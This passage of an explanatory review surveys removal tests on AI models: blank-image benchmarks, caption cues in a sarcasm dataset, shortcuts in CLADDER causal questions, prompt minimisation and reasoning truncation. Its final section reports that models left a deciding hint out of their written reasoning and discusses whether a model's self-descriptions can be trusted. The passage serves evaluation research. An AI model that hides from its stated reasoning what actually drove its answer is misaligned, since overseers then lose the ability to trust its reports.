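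On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, the models scored between 38% and 51% without the image. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would give 25%, although Lan and colleagues describe the models' scores as near chance. The wording of the questions and options probably accounts for part of the models' scores on this benchmark.

The object tests are more informative than the averages. A black shape in the outline of a baseball glove still suggests a glove, so answering "yes" isn't clearly a mistake. With the whole rectangle around the object blacked out, the models answered "yes" between 44% and 84% of the time. Replacing the object leaves no outline, but they still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, so the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field, seems to be enough to produce that answer.

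Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the models preferred "yes", using the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.99 and "no" 0.01, the margin is 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, the margin is 0.4, although the answer is the same. The margins fell whenever the researchers removed or replaced the object, so the models used it, even in many cases where their answers stayed the same. The models rarely answered that they could not tell. When the researchers removed the image and added an "unknown" option, six of the seven models never chose that option, and InternVL3 chose it 11% of the time.

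### Questions that give away the answer

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open models on questions about Wikipedia diagrams. On average, the models correctly answered 80.6% of the simplest questions, which concern visible elements, such as which colour stands for a television channel in a chart. After Chi and colleagues replaced the diagrams with a blank image, the models still scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and some came close to their normal accuracy. Chi and colleagues put the overall effect of language clues at about 15%, and found it weaker in larger models.

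If a model can answer a share k of the questions without the image and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it will score k + (1 − k)/4. A blank-image score of 40% would therefore mean that it can answer 20% of the questions without the image, but this calculation can't identify which ones. In one example, the largest LLaMA model wrote that the chart's key was missing, inferred that the channel would have a distinctive colour, and correctly chose teal, though a random guess would also be right one time in four.

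When they built the benchmark, Chi and colleagues had already discarded questions that a check found answerable without the diagram. The blank-image scores suggest that such a check misses many clues, perhaps because some clues make one option more likely without settling the question. Such clues can still raise the average score over hundreds of questions.

### When models do better without the image

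A model that needs the image should do worse without it, but in *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) found that three of four models did better. They paired each of 1,000 images with three captions: a sarcastic one from social media, a literal description by a language model, and a caption from another, similar image. The models classified each caption as sarcastic or not. The main measure, paired accuracy, gives credit only if a model recognises the sarcastic caption and also rejects the mismatched one for the same image, so guessing scores 25%.

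| Model | Image and caption (%) | Caption only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.3 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.2 | 2.6 |

The captions account for much of this. Mukhametsharip and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the captions alone, and it labelled 99.6% of them correctly, compared with 85.8% for people who saw the images. The classifier can hardly be better than people at recognizing sarcasm, so it must have learned to tell social media posts from the other captions by their style. Like the 2018 tests, this result shows which cues in the dataset reveal the labels.

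The removal test doesn't explain why adding the image made the models worse. One likely reason is that the image changed how readily they answered "yes". With the image, InternVL2.5 recognised only 7.7% of the sarcastic captions but rejected 98.0% of the mismatched ones, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. Qwen2.5-VL behaved similarly when it answered directly. Yet it scored a random sarcastic caption above a random mismatched one 90% of the time, so it could usually tell them apart, but its threshold for "yes" was too high. A better score without the image may therefore come from a shifted threshold instead of better use of the caption. The comparison for Qwen2.5-VL is also uneven, because its 38.3% comes from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, while its score with a direct prompt was 13.4%.

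In a further experiment, Mukhametsharip and colleagues found more direct evidence of reliance on surface clues. They added a few words to mismatched captions and presented those words as text found in the image. LLaVA's accuracy on these captions fell from 85.9% to 9.4%, although the original captions still did not match the images. All four models are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

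### Removing the causes from a causal question

Partial-input tests also work on text alone. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) applied one to commercial frontier models in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They studied CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question gives some background, a causal graph (a statement of which variables affect which) and several probabilities. Working out a causal effect from the probabilities usually requires the graph. When they removed the background, the graph or both, the overall accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

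Many of the questions have a shortcut. For example, a question may state that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it, then ask whether the drug increases the chance of recovery. For nearly all questions of this type, comparing the first two probabilities gives the correct answer, regardless of the graph. A random forest that used only superficial features of the text reached 87% accuracy across all question types, roughly the level of current language models.

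Clarke and colleagues think the frontier models most likely learned these shortcuts from CLADDER questions in their training data. They showed that this is possible by training four open models that had probably seen few or no such questions. Before this training, the models scored between 52% and 64%. All four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

The removal test fits this account but doesn't prove it. Someone who understands causation but doesn't have the graph might reasonably assume the simplest case and compare the same two numbers. The test shows that models rarely need the graph to answer correctly, but not how they use it when it is there. CounterBench, a similar set of causal questions from a different generator, provides stronger evidence. Models that did well on CLADDER performed no better than chance on it.

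### How much of a prompt can go?

Instead of removing a part chosen in advance, one can search for the smallest prompt that preserves the output. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, did this for a few-shot prompt, which contains worked examples of a task. Theirs had 1,749 characters. It showed how to turn two requests for Python functions into numbered requirements and then into a logical formula. Their method needs only the model's outputs, and it borrows a procedure called delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a fault:

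1. Split the prompt into two pieces and test each one alone. If one preserves the output, keep only that piece and start again.
2. Otherwise, remove one piece at a time. If the rest preserves the output, delete the piece permanently and continue.
3. If no removal works, split the prompt into twice as many pieces and repeat. Stop when the pieces can't get any smaller.

At the end, no remaining piece can be removed on its own, although removing two together might still work. Backward selection with a fixed filling has the same limit. Starting with large pieces saves many runs when long passages are unnecessary.

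The fidelity check compares logical formulas and ignores wording. After each deletion, the model applies the shortened prompt to two new tasks, each with two programming requests. The formulas must match those from the full prompt on both tasks, in each of two runs. Alfageeh and colleagues treat a prompt that passes only once as unresolved. They applied the procedure to six open models at two temperatures.

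| Model | Removed at temperature 0 (%) | Removed at temperature 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.8 | 78.4 |

On average, 65.3% of the characters were unnecessary. The searches mostly deleted ordinary prose and the notes on how one request relates to the next, and more often kept the labels and the numbered requirements. But all 12 searches started from the same prompt, so the average is weak evidence about few-shot prompts in general.

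The claim that the shortened prompts fully preserve the output is also too strong. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each final prompt ten more times. Four of the six models matched the original results every time at temperature 0, and three did at 0.5. Only Gemma did so at both temperatures. Such failures are likely because a search that tests many candidates will often accept one that passed by luck. A prompt that works 80% of the time has a 64% chance of passing two checks in a row, but only an 11% chance of passing ten.

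Other models could not always use the shortened prompts. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 transfers between models produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Llama 3.3 70B's prompt, about 29 tokens long, averaged about 49% on other models, and Qwen 2.5 32B's prompt worked on none of them. The deleted text was therefore unnecessary only for the model that guided the search. A large model may recognise a format from just a few symbols that a smaller one needs in full.

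The result also depends on choosing carefully what to delete. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, shortened the questions themselves by fixed rules. They first removed words such as articles and prepositions, then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, and finally the verbs as well. Accuracy fell as they removed more, in the worst cases to single digits. Shorter questions also tended to produce longer answers, a change that a test would miss if it checked only the final choice. Under the mildest rule, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question but wrote 18 more.

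### Removing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test the effect of removing this text too. In a truncation test, a researcher cuts the reasoning off after a chosen step and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same with no reasoning at all, the text wasn't necessary for it. But the model may still have used the text in the original run, since an answer, like a loan approval, can have two sufficient grounds. The reasoning may also correctly describe steps that the model can carry out without writing them down. If the answer changes, the steps aren't necessarily responsible, because the deleted passage may have ended with "so the answer is B" and the model may have been repeating that conclusion.

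Adeyemi and colleagues tested a gentler form of removal. They left the questions complete and told eight models to write in an increasingly clipped style, with the strictest instruction asking for the answer alone. On classification questions, accuracy held up even under quite severe limits, but the text changed under much milder ones. A second model judged whether each short response and the same model's normal response implied each other. Across the six models that they did not class as reasoning models, 51.9% of all responses in the mildest clipped style were correct but failed this comparison.

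The result shows that a correct final answer is a poor guide to whether the explanation stayed the same. It doesn't show that half of the answers rested on different reasoning, because two sound solutions can include different details, and then neither implies the other. Length alone doesn't account for the failures, since their share rose to 80.4% when Adeyemi and colleagues compared texts of matching length.

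Two details complicate the accuracy results. GPT-5.4 does much of its reasoning in hidden text, so an instruction to write less shortens what the user sees without removing that reasoning. Accuracy can also rise just because the program that extracts answers finds them more easily in short responses. On science questions, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy appeared to improve by 35.3 points when it wrote less, but the share of its responses from which the program could extract an answer also rose, from 49% to 88%.

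PragMatch includes the reverse experiment, in which the models answered either directly or after four written steps about the image, the caption, their joint meaning and the author's intended message. With the steps, the share of sarcastic captions that InternVL2.5 recognised rose from 7.7% to 65.4%, while its accuracy on mismatched captions fell from 98.0% to 39.9%. More than half of its answers must have changed, but its accuracy on both kinds of caption together only rose from 52.9% to 53.3% because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

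### Can a model predict the result of a removal test?

Instead of running a removal test, one could ask the model to predict the result. In 2025 research, models left a hint out of their written reasoning even though it had determined their answer. Following that work, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, choosing the suggested option at random. They ran Qwen3-8B on each question with and without the hint, and recorded whether its answer changed and to what. The answer changed in about half of the cases. They then trained a copy of the model to predict, from the question and the hint, whether the answer would change and what it would change to.

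The trained copy predicted both results correctly 83.4% of the time. Without training, Qwen3-8B did so 8.9% of the time, and it predicted that the hint affected its answer in only 8.6% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict Qwen's behaviour, was right 58.1% of the time. Li and colleagues take Qwen's advantage over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

There may be a simpler reason for that advantage. To predict Qwen's answer without the hint, the copy only has to ignore the hint and answer the question. Its answer will usually match because it is nearly the same model, whereas Llama would often choose a different option. If so, the copy predicts the test's result by repeating the test internally, which is useful but doesn't require knowing how the answer came about.

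Li and colleagues tested only the removal of a short hint at the end of a question, which can be checked directly with one extra call to the model. Predicting the result instead of running the tests would save much more computation on an input with many removable parts, because each added part doubles the number of possible tests. Their experiment doesn't show whether the training carries over to such inputs. They recommend checking a model's self-descriptions against actual experiments when the stakes are high.
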